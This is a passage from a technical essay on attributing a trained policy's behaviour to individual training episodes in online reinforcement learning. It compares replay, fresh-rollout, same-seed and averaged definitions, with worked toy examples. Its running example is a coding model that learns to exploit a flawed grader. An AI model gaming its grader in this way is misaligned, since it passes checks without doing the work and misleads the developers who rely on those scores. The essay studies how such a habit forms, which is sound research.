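The bracket is now the change in behavior that the rest of training causes. A possible future contributes a lot if the episode makes it much more likely and training in that future greatly changes the behavior. Rege compares this to a covariance. If every possible future leads to the same behavior, the term is zero. This would happen if the grader's flaw were so easy to find that every run ended up exploiting it at the same rate, whichever episodes came first.

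The term is also zero if the later data do not depend on the learner, as in supervised learning or with the passive agents of Ostrovski and colleagues, which learned from games that another agent played. Rege proves that the expected fresh-rollout effect then equals the expected replay effect, though this equality holds only on average over the logs that could have followed. Rege also proves that when the data do depend on the learner, replays cannot in general supply the missing term.

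### One rerun or many?

Liu and colleagues define a similar quantity, RL-LOO (for "leave-one-out"). They remove one use of a sample from one minibatch and continue training, "including the induced changes in future sampling". With the signs used here, their definition is

$$\text{RL-LOO} = B(\theta_{T+1}) - B(\tilde\theta_{T+1})$$

where the tilde marks the model trained without that use of the sample. The formula treats this as a single model, but fresh sampling can produce many. It therefore leaves open whether B should come from one rerun or from the mean of several.

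In their experiments, Liu and colleagues average over reruns. Their main error bound instead ignores minibatch noise, so each update uses the average gradient over all the data that the current policy might collect. This gives a single altered run, which may differ from the average of the real ones. In a real run, a policy with a small chance of exploiting the grader may or may not do so, and the two cases can lead to very different models. With averaged updates, the exploit contributes to every update in proportion to its small probability.

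A similar question arises about the original model. The general definition of influence by Li and colleagues takes an expectation over the randomness in training, but subtracts the behavior of the one model that training produced. Suppose the coding run landed in the first row of the table, with a final rate of 0.50. Subtracting the average rate without the exploit gives 0.50 − 0.12 = 0.38, compared with 0.22 under Rege's definition. The extra 0.16 is luck, because the average run with the exploit would have reached only 0.34. A developer could detect this by repeatedly rerunning training from the checkpoint with nothing removed. Their average rate would still be 0.16 below the original model's.

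To avoid reruns, Liu and colleagues estimate the effect from the log by following the parameter difference Δ through each update. The replay formula from the previous section gains a second term:

$$\Delta_{k+1} \approx (I - \eta_k H_k)\,\Delta_k \;-\; \frac{\eta_k}{b}\sum_{x} g_x\,\big(s_x \cdot \Delta_{\text{start}}\big)$$

Here b is the minibatch size, g_x the gradient of the loss on sample x, s_x the gradient of the log-probability of producing x, and Δ_start the parameter difference at the start of the round. The product in brackets approximates the relative change in the probability of producing x. If the altered policy would have been 10 percent less likely to produce a logged exploit, the estimator subtracts 10 percent of that exploit's contribution to the update.

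### Direct and indirect effects

Statisticians in medicine and the social sciences split effects in a similar way. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher* (2019) describes *mediation analysis* as estimating how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator, and how much takes other paths. According to *On Partial Identification of the Pure Direct Effect* (2015), Robins and Greenland formalized the split in 1992 by defining "pure" direct and indirect effects, which Pearl renamed "natural" effects in 2001.

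Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Treated patients take more aspirin, which may affect the disease. The drug's total effect includes whatever the extra aspirin does. The natural direct effect is the effect of giving patients the drug while they take only as much aspirin as they would have taken without it. The natural indirect effect is the effect of withholding the drug but having patients take as much aspirin as they would have taken with it.

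The fresh-rollout effect fits this scheme if removing the episode corresponds to giving the drug and the later episodes to the aspirin. This match is an inference from comparing the formulas; Rege relates the definition to a neighboring field, the study of sequential interventions. Apart from the sign, the natural direct effect of removal equals the expected replay effect, because the learner without the episode trains on data that the original learner would have collected. In the natural indirect effect, the learner keeps the episode but trains on data that the learner without it would have collected.

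As Pearl reports, Robins and Greenland pointed out that measuring natural direct effects in medicine would require testing the same patients both with and without treatment. The equivalent is much less difficult for a developer, who can restore a checkpoint, let the original learner continue from it several times, and replay each resulting log without the episode.

The comparison also shows that there is no unique way to divide an effect between the routes. Pearl proves that direct and indirect effects add up to the total in linear models, but they need not in other models. In the table, the indirect effect is 0.4 × (0.50 − 0.10) = 0.16. Adding the direct effect of 0.08 gives 0.24, although the total is only 0.22. The sum is too high because the first exploit's update matters more when many exploits follow. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* treats this kind of overlap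 as a separate component, the mediated interaction. The exact formula above avoids counting it twice by measuring the shift in data on the learner without the episode, which is why that share was 0.14. For a very small change in weight, the overlap is a product of two very small changes, so it is negligible.

The interaction can also be the entire effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Mackenzie of a drug that activates certain proteins and then attacks a disease together with them. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins work alone, so both natural effects are zero even though the treatment works. Now suppose that either the first exploit or the later ones would be enough to teach the coding model to cheat, and that the later ones occur only if the first does. Removing either the first exploit or the later ones while keeping the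 other leaves the habit intact, so both natural effects of removal are zero. But an altered learner that collects its own data encounters neither, and never learns to cheat.

### Systems that respond to changes

The same distinction matters in deployed systems that learn from their users. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) studies the software that placed ads on Bing's search pages. It explains that replaying a log works only if one knows every step between the change and the measurement. That condition holds for an image classifier, because the images stay the same whichever classifier labels them. In advertising, a change to the system changes which ads people see, and therefore what they click and what advertisers later bid.

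For some questions, Bottou and colleagues deliberately excluded these responses. They varied the minimum score an ad needed to appear in a prominent position, recorded 22 million pages, and used them to predict the results of reducing that minimum by about 18 percent. A separate test of the reduction closely matched the predictions. But they assigned pages to the test at random, regardless of who was viewing them, so that it would also leave out users' longer-term reactions. The match therefore supports the estimate of the immediate effect but doesn't show what would happen once people had adapted.

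Later in the paper, they let advertisers respond. The effect of a small change is then a direct term plus a sum, over advertisers, of the change in each bid times that bid's effect on the result. This has the same form as Rege's split, and Rege cites the work as close in spirit. The main difference is that the advertising formula describes a market that has reached a new equilibrium, whereas a training run stops after a set number of rounds.

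The advertising case also raises a question about people who respond to a training run. Suppose engineers noticed exploits in round 20 and repaired the grader. Without the first exploit, they might not have found the flaw, and it might have remained. A rerun that still repairs the grader in round 20 keeps the engineers' response fixed, just as a replay keeps the data fixed. Rege's definition can include such responses, because the probability of each new episode may depend on the whole history so far. But the experimenter would have to know what the engineers would have done.

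### Is an episode responsible for what it sets in motion?

A critic might say that the policy learned very little from the first exploit and the rest from the several hundred later ones. The fresh-rollout effect would then overstate the first exploit's influence by including theirs.

Part of this criticism applies to single reruns. Almost any change in the parameters will change some later answers, and after enough rounds the two runs may have little in common. If the altered run ends differently, the difference could be an accident that any other small change would also have caused. Averaging over reruns removes this problem, because an episode then has no effect through the data route if it changes which answers the policy happens to sample but not the probabilities of the possible logs. The first exploit gets credit for later ones only to the extent that it made them more likely.

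Whether that credit is appropriate depends on the question. Pearl notes that in a hiring discrimination case, the court wants to know whether an applicant's sex affected the decision directly, apart from any effect through qualifications. But someone deciding whether to give patients the headache-inducing drug needs to know its total effect, including that of the aspirin they take for the headaches. A developer who wants to know whether the model would have learned to cheat without the first exploit also needs the total effect, because the later exploits were how the habit developed.

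The critic is right, however, that these effects are not shares of responsibility. If three exploits formed a chain in which each was necessary for the next, removing any one could prevent the habit. Each would then be credited with the full effect, and the three effects would add up to three times the habit. An episode's measured effect also depends on the rest of the training setup. With a sound grader, the same answer would have earned no reward and would not have started the habit.

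Rege offers an intermediate measure that counts only the nearer consequences. The altered learner influences data collection for L rounds, after which collection returns to the original learner. When L is zero, this gives the expected replay effect, and when L covers all the remaining rounds, it gives the fresh-rollout effect. For small changes in weight, each additional round adds a separate contribution, so a developer can see how much of the effect enters at each round. If the first three rounds account for nearly all of the effect, the episode mattered mainly because of the data it led the policy to collect soon afterward.

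One could implement this with two learners that train on the same episodes, except that only one receives the removed episode's update. The learner without the update collects the episodes for the first L rounds, and the learner with it collects them from then on. This still does not cut off all later consequences, because the learner with the update has trained on L rounds of the other's episodes by the time it takes over. If those episodes contained no exploits, it has only the first exploit to learn from, and it may collect far fewer exploits than the real run did.

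## What does averaging over random seeds measure, and which randomness is averaged?

A computer's random number generator starts from a number called the *seed*. Reusing a seed repeats the draws, and changing it gives new ones. The expected fresh-rollout effect averages over the draws that follow the episode. One can also average over every draw in the run, or over none. The episode's influence can differ by a factor of a hundred depending on this choice.

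### Where does the randomness come from?

| Source | What it determines | Does the seed control it? |
|---|---|---|
| Initialization | Starting values of untrained parameters | Yes |
| Data order | Which prompts come up in each round, and how episodes fall into minibatches | Yes |
| Sampling | Every token or action in every episode | Yes |
| Environment | Simulator noise, results from outside tools, verdicts of a grader that is itself a language model | Often only partly |
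| Hardware numerics | The last digits of each sum | Not always |

A language model has usually had much other training before reinforcement learning, so initialization affects only new parts, such as PPO's critic. Numerics vary because a chip may add the same numbers in a different order and round differently. These small differences can grow, as they did for Sheng and colleagues, so a same-seed comparison, like a replay, needs a check that a rerun with nothing removed reproduces the original model.

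Some sources of randomness add more noise than others. In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) measured the noise from batches and from initialization separately in small image classifiers. They removed one training image at a time, retrained, and tested whether the loss on a test image changed by more than noise would explain. The test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the removal had no effect. For 150 images of handwritten digits, the average p-value was 0.025 when only the batches varied and 0.331 when the initialization varied. For 500 small photographs, the figures were 0.487 and 0.692. The test treats all 2,500 pairings of 50 saved models with 50 others as independent, which makes the p-values too small, so the noise was probably worse than these figures suggest. Even so, the digit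 results show that an influence that is detectable when only the batches vary can be hidden by noise when the initialization varies.

### Four comparisons

Write ξ for all the random draws in a run, and B_w(ξ) for the final behavior when the episode has weight w. The simplest comparison reruns training with the same seed:

$$I_{\text{same seed}} = B_1(\xi) - B_0(\xi)$$

A rerun with a new seed replaces ξ in the second term with ξ′, which has the same draws up to the episode but different ones afterwards. The other two comparisons are averages, either over the later draws given the history h, or over all of ξ:

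$$I_{\text{later}} = \mathbb{E}\big[B_1(\xi) - B_0(\xi)\mid h\big], \qquad I_{\text{whole}} = \mathbb{E}\big[B_1(\xi) - B_0(\xi)\big]$$

The first average is the expected fresh-rollout effect under another name.

The invented numbers from the previous section show how much the comparisons can differ. The coding model's run had a 0.6 probability of collecting many exploits with the first exploit and a 0.2 probability without it. Suppose the real run collected many and ended with an exploit rate of 0.50.

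| Comparison | Draws that vary | Influence of the first exploit |
|---|---|---|
| One rerun, same seed | None | 0.10 or 0.45, depending on how the draws carry over |
| One rerun, new seed after the episode | Later draws, in the altered run only | 0.10 with probability 0.2, 0.45 with probability 0.8 |
| Average over later draws | Later draws, in both arms | 0.22 |
| Average over whole runs | All draws | About 0.002 |

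The last figure is small because, as in the previous section, it describes a round 3 position that contains an exploit in only 1 percent of runs.

### What stands in for the episode in other runs?

In supervised learning, a given example is in the dataset for every run, so its influence averaged over runs has a clear meaning. An on-policy episode usually exists only in the run that produced it. A policy that writes answers of several thousand tokens will almost never write the same one twice, and with a different seed it may not see the same prompt in a given round. An average over whole runs therefore has to measure the influence of something other than the episode itself.

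It can be about a *position* in training, such as the first episode, whatever it was. Rege's slot-level influence is the formal version. Rege defines it for a small change in weight, and the version for complete removal is

$$\bar I_t = \sum_h P(h)\,\big[\Psi_1(h) - \Psi_0(h)\big]$$

where P(h) is the probability of each possible history through round t, which is the same in both arms. This average would help a developer who wants to know whether early rounds shape the final policy more than late ones. It says little about how one model came to cheat, because successful exploits, failed exploits and ordinary answers all enter the same sum and may cancel out.

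The question can also be about a *kind* of episode. A developer could write a rule, such as "give zero weight to the first rewarded exploit, whenever it occurs", and apply it in every altered run. The rule always has a definite result, but runs without exploits contribute zero, so the developer has to decide whether to count them. The developer also needs a reliable way to recognize exploits during training. If only the first exploit gets zero weight, the learner can still learn from the second. Giving every exploit zero weight instead measures the overall contribution of the flaw in the grader.

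Finally, the developer can *insert* the recorded episode by hand into round 3 of many runs and compare them with runs that don't receive it. Nautiyal's planted "frobnitz" replies are a similar intervention. The inserted text is identical across runs, but different policies learn from it. One policy might have been quite likely to write that answer and another might have written it once in a million attempts, and training on it can affect them very differently. Rege treats the same content as causally distinct when it appears at different times or in different states of the learner, and therefore ties influence to a particular occurrence.

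There is evidence that the influence of kinds of data carries over between runs better than the influence of individual examples, even when every run has the same data. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on web text and four kinds of arithmetic material, then tested them on a combination of operations that the training data left out. They scored blocks of 512 tokens by their estimated influence on this test. In the main model, over stretches of 100 training steps, the scores predicted the results of retraining well, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.99. But when they scored the same blocks in runs with a different seed, batch size or optimizer, the rankings from different runs were nearly unrelated, with a correlation of at most 0.09.

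The pattern by kind of material did repeat. Worked examples and simple arithmetic facts made up 2.1 to 2.6 times their normal share of both the most helpful and the most harmful 5 percent of blocks. When Lee and colleagues removed all worked examples from a later stretch of training, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they removed an equal number of random blocks. The worked examples had the same format as the test, so part of this effect may come from learning the format. These models learned from fixed data. In online learning, where the episodes change from run to run, the influence of a single episode probably carries over even less.

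### Can both runs use the same random numbers?

A same-seed rerun avoids the identity problem, because it compares the real run with an altered version of itself. It can also reduce noise. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, use shared random numbers to compare finished language models on benchmarks. If R and R′ are the scores of two models, then

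$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{separate}}(R - R') = \mathrm{Var}_{\text{shared}}(R - R') + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{shared}}(R, R')$$

When the two models tend to succeed and fail on the same draws, the covariance is positive, and comparing them on shared draws is less noisy. The average difference stays the same because sharing changes only which outputs are paired, not how likely each output is. In their experiments, sharing cut the number of samples needed by up to 75 percent.

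Training offers less opportunity for this. Once the altered policy picks a different token, it uses the next random number to continue a different sentence. If all answers draw from a single stream of random numbers and one answer becomes longer, every later answer also gets different numbers than it did in the original run. An engineer can keep the numbers matched by deriving each one from the round, prompt, attempt and token position, but the texts can still diverge, and so can the policies that learn from them.

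*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) shows how quickly this happens. The researchers took text from one model, inferred sampling noise that could have produced it, and used that noise to generate text from a modified model. After instruction tuning, a sentence about an Egyptian weightlifter became one about an Egyptian squash player. Even an edit meant only to make the model place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris changed unrelated sentences by 10 to 15 percent, measured by edit distance. These continuations were at most 25 tokens long, while a training run samples millions of tokens and learns from them.

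The same-seed answer also depends on how the software turns random numbers into choices. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) gives an example with four possible outcomes, in which the real run produced outcome 2.

| Outcome | Original probability | Altered probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
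| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

One way to sample is to lay the outcomes end to end on a line from 0 to 1, each as long as its probability, and draw a number uniformly. Since the real run produced outcome 2, the number was between 0.25 and 0.50. If the outcomes lie in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the altered probabilities place outcome 3 in that interval. If the order is 1, 2, 4, 3, they place outcome 4 there. Both samplers have the same probabilities, so we couldn't tell from any amount of data which is right.

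Oberst and Sontag find outcome 3 unintuitive because its probability fell while outcome 2's stayed the same. They propose a condition called *counterfactual stability*, under which an outcome can change only to one whose probability has risen relative to its own. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) gives a simple case. If the sampler chose token A over token B when their probabilities were 0.6 and 0.4, it must choose A again when they are 0.7 and 0.3. The *Gumbel-max* sampler satisfies the condition. It adds independent noise from a Gumbel distribution to each outcome's log-probability and picks the outcome with the highest total. In the four-outcome example, it would repeat outcome 2 in 77 percent of cases and switch to outcome 4 in the other 23 percent.

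Corvelo Benz and colleagues note that the default sampler in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, works this way. A developer can therefore often find out how the tokens in a run were generated, which is rarely possible in medicine. But the same-seed answer depends partly on the sampler. Another sampler with identical probabilities would give the same averages but might reverse the answer for this run.

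Nobody knows the mechanism behind draws from outside the developer's software, such as a human rater's mood. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti therefore compute upper and lower bounds over all the causal models that fit the known probabilities in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026). Without further assumptions, these bounds often run from 0 to 1, so the paper adds counterfactual stability and a related condition to narrow them. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) warns that loose bounds quickly compound over several steps, and a training run has many steps.

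### The case for studying one particular run

Averages avoid this ambiguity, but they may not answer the question a developer has. In *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) object that scores based on retraining measure an example's average contribution to the algorithm, so they are the same for every model the algorithm might produce, while people often want to know about one specific model. Their method adds up each example's contribution to the change in loss at every update of the actual run, using that run's batches.

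Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, make a similar case with a formula. Let f be the result of training on an altered dataset, and f̂ a prediction of it. The expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(f)$$

A better method can reduce the first term, but no method can remove the second, which comes from randomness in training. Fixing the seed and every other source of randomness makes the second term zero, so accurate prediction becomes possible. MAGIC makes such predictions by calculating the derivative of the final model's behavior with respect to each example's weight, through every training update. For random removals of 1 percent of an image dataset, its predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the results of retraining, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. Ilyas and Engstrom add that averaging these single-run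 answers over seeds gives the usual average. The single-run answers cannot be recovered from that average.

This argument is strong when the data are fixed, but it is hard to carry over to online learning. MAGIC requires the final behavior to respond smoothly to the weights, and sampled tokens do not. If the seed is fixed and an episode's weight changes very slightly, every token stays the same, so the derivative equals that of a replay and misses the data route. A larger change flips a token somewhere, and the run may go in another direction. Averaging over later draws restores smoothness because the probability of each token changes gradually. Rege's conditional target is a compromise that keeps the history of the particular run and averages only over what could have followed.

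Long runs cause problems even with fixed data. When Lee and colleagues applied MAGIC to a complete run of 30,518 steps, 44.7 percent of the scores were not finite numbers. Limiting the size of the intermediate values fixed this, but the resulting scores correlated with retraining at only 0.17 to 0.22.

### When the average describes no actual run

Suppose that in each of the coding model's runs, the policy either discovers the flaw and exploits it at a rate of 0.60, or never discovers it and stays at a rate of 0.02. The policy discovers the flaw in 50 percent of runs with the first exploit and in 40 percent of runs without it. The mean influence of the first exploit is then 0.10 × 0.58 = 0.058, but in any single run, removing it either changes the rate by 0.58, up or down, or leaves it the same.

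The averages also don't determine how often removing the first exploit would have prevented the habit. It might prevent the habit in 10 percent of runs and never cause it. Or it might prevent the habit in all of the 50 percent of runs that would have developed it, and cause it in another 40 percent. So among runs that learned to exploit the grader, the share that would not have done so without the first exploit could be anywhere from 20 to 100 percent. This share is called the *probability of necessity*, and Oberst and Sontag note that one cannot determine it without further assumptions. If we assume that the first exploit never prevents a run from discovering the flaw, the share is 20 percent.

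Real models sometimes show such clusters. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) reports on pretrained vision models whose further training differed only in how the data was divided into batches. In the two setups that generalized best, most seeds did well on all three unfamiliar test sets, but one or two of the five did much worse on all three. Five seeds are too few to establish the shape of a distribution, but the results show that data order alone can greatly affect what a model learns.

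One response is to compare whole distributions of outcomes instead of their averages. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) defines an example's influence as the difference between the distributions over runs with and without it. That difference can be measured by the change in mean, the change in variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which is how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. In a small regression task, removing one data point shifted the mean prediction the most, while removing another shifted it only modestly but made predictions vary much more from run to run. Comparing only means would have missed this second effect. For a rare but dangerous disposition, the share of runs that develop it may matter more than the mean rate.

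In the similarly titled *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025), Meeus, Shilov and colleagues study how influence on one target varies across training records, not across seeds. They trained 1,000 language models, each on a random half of 1,500 records, and compared the average loss of models that had seen a record with that of models that had not. Each record's influence is therefore an average over what else the models saw, and it can be low because near-duplicates often take the record's place. A whole-run average in online learning also averages over the other training data, because each run collects its own.

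### How many runs does it take to detect an influence?

Suppose the final behavior varies between runs with a standard deviation of σ, and the influence to detect is δ. For a test at the 5 percent level that detects a real influence of this size 80 percent of the time, the number of runs needed in each arm is about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

With an influence of 0.001 and a standard deviation of 0.02, this comes to about 6,300 runs with the episode and 6,300 without it. Halving the influence quadruples the number of runs. Using the same random numbers in paired runs multiplies that number by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their outcomes.

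| Influence | Separate draws | Shared draws, correlation 0.5 | Shared draws, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 250 | 130 | 25 |
| 0.001 | 6,300 | 3,100 | 630 |
| 0.0001 | 630,000 | 310,000 | 63,000 |

High correlations are unlikely once the two runs have diverged. Clusters make the influence harder to detect because they increase the standard deviation. In the two-cluster example, detecting the change from 40 to 50 percent would take about 385 runs per arm, even though the first exploit's mean influence there is 58 times as large as the 0.001 above.

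Averaging only over later draws takes less compute. Both arms start from the same checkpoint, so each rerun is shorter, and differences between histories add no noise. But the later draws can still be very noisy. Liu and colleagues describe the signal-to-noise ratio of individual samples in online reinforcement learning as extremely low. They used 32 reruns for each set of samples in the walking tasks. With that many reruns per arm, a test like the one above would reliably detect only influences of at least 0.7 standard deviations.

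Mlodozeniec and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same difficulty: "Leave-one-out is not broken, just noisy." If an estimate disagrees with a single retraining run, the estimator may still be accurate about the distribution, and the run may be an unusual draw from it.

Removing many samples at once, as Liu and colleagues did, gives a stronger signal. If the effects of 4,096 samples are independent and average zero, their combined effect is typically about 64 times that of one sample, and detecting it takes about 1/4,096 as many runs. But the result describes the group as a whole, which may include episodes that strengthened the behavior and others that weakened it.

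## How far apart are the answers for one small training run?

For a policy with a single parameter, we can calculate every answer exactly. The example below is invented, like the earlier figures for the coding model, but everything in it follows by arithmetic from an assumed starting point and learning rule.

Suppose the coding model gets the same task in every round. With probability p it takes a shortcut that fools the grader, and otherwise it solves the task honestly. The grader can't tell the difference, so both earn a reward of 1. The policy's only parameter is x, the log-odds of the shortcut, which makes p = sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Each round has one episode, and the learner applies the policy-gradient update with a learning rate of 2 and the plain reward in place of the advantage:

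$$\text{shortcut: } x \to x + 2(1-p), \qquad \text{honest answer: } x \to x - 2p$$

This rule has no baseline, so whatever the policy does becomes more likely. Chung, Thomas and colleagues call such behavior "committal" in *Beyond variance reduction* (2020). If the learner subtracted the average reward, which is 1 here, every update would be zero and no episode would have any influence. The same would happen in a GRPO group with only these two kinds of answer.

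The policy starts at p = 0.2. In the real run it takes the shortcut in both rounds, which raises p first to 0.553 and then to 0.752. The question is how much the first episode influenced the final p. The answers all come from the possible second rounds:

| First round | Probability of a shortcut in round 2 | Final p after a shortcut | Final p after an honest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut, as in the real run | 0.553 | 0.752 | 0.291 |
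| Shortcut, given zero weight | 0.200 | 0.553 | 0.144 |
| Honest answer | 0.144 | 0.482 | 0.112 |

The different definitions then give the following influences, calculated before rounding:

| Comparison | Final p with the episode | Final p without it | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of the log | 0.752 | 0.553 | 0.198 |
| Fresh second round, against the actual model | 0.752 | 0.225 on average | 0.526 |
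| Same random number in round 2, against the actual model | 0.752 | 0.292 on average | 0.460 |
| Second round averaged on both sides | 0.546 | 0.225 | 0.320 |
| Both rounds averaged on both sides | 0.241 | 0.225 | 0.016 |

There is no approximation error in this table, so the differences come from the definitions alone.

### Why replay gives a small number

Without the first update, the learner enters round 2 with a probability of only p = 0.2 of taking the shortcut. The replay still trains it on a shortcut because the log contains one, and this raises p to 0.553.

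The recorded shortcut also moves this learner further than it moved the original one, because the update is larger when the answer was less likely. It adds 1.6 to x at p = 0.2, compared with 0.89 at p = 0.553. The second episode therefore makes up for part of what the learner missed in the first.

Removing the second episode instead of the first also gives a replay effect of 0.198, because either removal leaves one shortcut, applied at p = 0.2. The two replay effects are equal even though the first episode made the second shortcut likely. The fresh-rollout effect is also 0.198 for the second episode, because there are no later data to change, but it is much larger for the first.

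### Fresh data and luck

If the altered learner collects its own second episode, it takes the shortcut with probability 0.2 and ends at 0.553, or answers honestly with probability 0.8 and ends at 0.144. A single rerun therefore gives an influence of either 0.198 or 0.608, and the mean over many reruns is 0.526.

As in the earlier example with two continuations, part of this mean is luck, because the actual policy had only a 0.553 chance of taking the second shortcut. If it had answered honestly, it would have ended at 0.291. Averaged over both possibilities, a run that keeps the first episode ends at 0.546, which is 0.206 below the actual model. Subtracting this 0.206, which is due to luck in round 2, reduces the influence from 0.526 to 0.320.

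Which answer is better depends on what we want to explain. If we want to know why this model has a shortcut rate of 0.752, the better answer is 0.526, because it includes the second draw, which is part of the explanation. The answer is 0.320 if we want to know how much the first episode raised the rate we should have expected after round 1.

### Reusing the random number

A same-seed rerun keeps the second draw instead of averaging over it. Suppose the software draws a number u uniformly between 0 and 1, and the learner takes the shortcut if u is below p. The logged run took the shortcut in round 2, so u was below 0.553. If u was below 0.2, the altered learner takes the shortcut as well, and the influence is 0.198. If u was between 0.2 and 0.553, the altered learner answers honestly, and the influence is 0.608.

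A developer who saved the seed knows which case applies, while one who has only the log can average the influence over the values of u that fit it. Given that u is below 0.553, the chance that it is below 0.2 is 0.2/0.553 ≈ 0.36, so the average influence is 0.36 × 0.198 + 0.64 × 0.608 ≈ 0.460.

This is lower than the 0.526 from fresh draws because the recorded shortcut is evidence about u, which raises the altered learner's chance of a shortcut from 0.20 to 0.36. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that with the Gumbel-max sampler, inferring the noise from an observed token and reusing it always makes that token more likely in the altered version. With only two possible actions, this sampler gives the same result as the rule for u.

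As with the four outcomes in the previous section, another sampler with the same probabilities can give a different result. Because 0.553 and 0.2 sum to less than 1, a contrived sampler could assign the original learner's shortcuts and the altered learner's shortcuts to separate values of u. The altered learner would then always answer honestly when the original took the shortcut, and the influence would be 0.608. Across all samplers with the right probabilities, the average same-seed influence can be anything from 0.460 to 0.608. The rule for u gives 0.460 because it makes the two learners agree as often as possible.

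### How much comes through the data?

The 0.320 does not depend on chance in round 2, so we can divide it between the update route and the data route. The expected replay effect averages over the two logs that the original learner could have collected. The replay effect is 0.198 if the second answer is also a shortcut, and 0.291 − 0.144 = 0.147 if it is honest. Weighted by their probabilities, 0.553 and 0.447, these effects average 0.175.

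The remaining 0.145 is the effect of the changed data. The first episode raises the probability of a second shortcut by 0.353. For the learner without the first update, taking a shortcut instead of answering honestly changes the final p by 0.410. Multiplying the two gives 0.353 × 0.410 ≈ 0.145.

We could also measure the changed data's effect on the learner that keeps the first update. The difference is then 0.752 − 0.291 = 0.461, so the data route contributes 0.163 and the update route 0.157. Both splits add up to 0.320, but the larger route is different in each. Each route's contribution differs between the splits by the interaction that Pearl's definitions allow for, which is only 0.018 here.

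Either way, close to half of the effect comes through the data after one later round. In Liu and colleagues' walking tasks, by contrast, including the data route hardly improved their estimates. The shortcut example is designed to exaggerate that route, with one episode almost tripling the chance that the policy repeats it.

The gap between replay and fresh data also widens if the run continues. If the policy takes the shortcut in a third round too, it ends at 0.833. A replay without the first episode still contains two shortcuts and ends at 0.752, so the replay effect drops from 0.198 to 0.081. The effect averaged over all later draws falls only from 0.320 to 0.301. The replay effect shrinks more because the later shortcuts stay in the log and still reinforce the behavior, as the several hundred later exploits did in the earlier example.

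### Why the average over whole runs is almost zero

The last comparison measures the influence of the first episode, whatever it was. That episode is a shortcut in 20 percent of runs and an honest answer in the other 80 percent. An honest answer makes later shortcuts less likely. After an honest first answer, the average final p is 0.165, compared with 0.225 if that answer has zero weight, so its influence is −0.061. The average influence over both kinds of run is 0.2 × 0.320 + 0.8 × (−0.061) ≈ 0.016.

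Even the small figure of 0.016 depends on how we measure the behavior. A first shortcut adds 1.6 to x and a first honest answer subtracts 0.4, so with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, the average change in x is zero. The same is true in every later round, at any value of p, because both answers earn the same reward. If we measured the shortcut tendency by x instead of p, the average influence over whole runs would therefore be zero. The 0.016 comes only from the curve of the sigmoid, because at low values of p a rise in x changes p more than an equal fall does.

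The first episode therefore matters even when its average effect is near zero, because it pushes some runs strongly toward the shortcut and others more weakly away from it. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) show in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that GRPO can behave similarly even though it has a baseline. They trained a toy policy with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct. When the three correct outputs started out equally likely, one of them became dominant in each of five runs. The first correct output dominated three runs, and the other two dominated one each. When the starting probabilities were in the ratio 4:2:1, the output that started out most likely dominated all five.

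They attribute the result to a feedback loop. GRPO gives all correct outputs in a group the same advantage, so a correct output that the policy happens to sample more often gets more updates, which make it more likely to be sampled again. The loop needs some incorrect outputs to keep the rewards within a group unequal. An output whose probability has fallen far below one over the group size rarely appears in a group, so it has little chance to recover.

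Early luck can even outweigh a difference in reward. Chung and colleagues trained a policy to choose between an option with a reward of 1 and an option with a reward of 0. They used a baseline of −1, so choosing either option made the policy more likely to choose it again. They did 100 runs at each of three learning rates. From the lowest rate to the highest, 5, 14 and 22 percent of runs settled on the option with a reward of 0.

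### Can the answers have opposite signs?

In the shortcut example, all the definitions at least agree that the first shortcut raised the final p. Rege proves that the definitions can disagree even about the direction of an effect. In a two-round bandit, an episode's expected replay effect can be negative while its expected fresh-rollout effect is positive. The theorem is about derivatives with respect to the episode's weight.

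The learner in the proof chooses between a better option, which always gives a reward of 1, and a worse one, which gives a reward of 1 with probability slightly below 1 and otherwise gives nothing. The behavior of interest is the learner's final probability of choosing the better option. After a reward, the learner shifts its log-odds toward the option it chose by a step size divided by its current probability of choosing that option. If it gets no reward, the log-odds stay the same.

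The following case fits the proof. The learner starts with a probability of 1/4 for the better option, chooses it and receives the reward. The first step size is (ln 3)/4, so the log-odds rise by ln 3, from −ln 3 to 0, and the probability becomes exactly 1/2. The second step size is 2, and the worse option pays with probability 0.9. Raising the weight of the first episode slightly raises the probability entering round 2 at a rate of 0.275. What follows depends on the second round:

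| Second round | Probability | Final probability of the better option | Replay derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better option, reward | 0.50 | 0.982 | −0.019 |
| Worse option, reward | 0.45 | 0.018 | −0.019 |
| Worse option, no reward | 0.05 | 0.500 | +0.275 |

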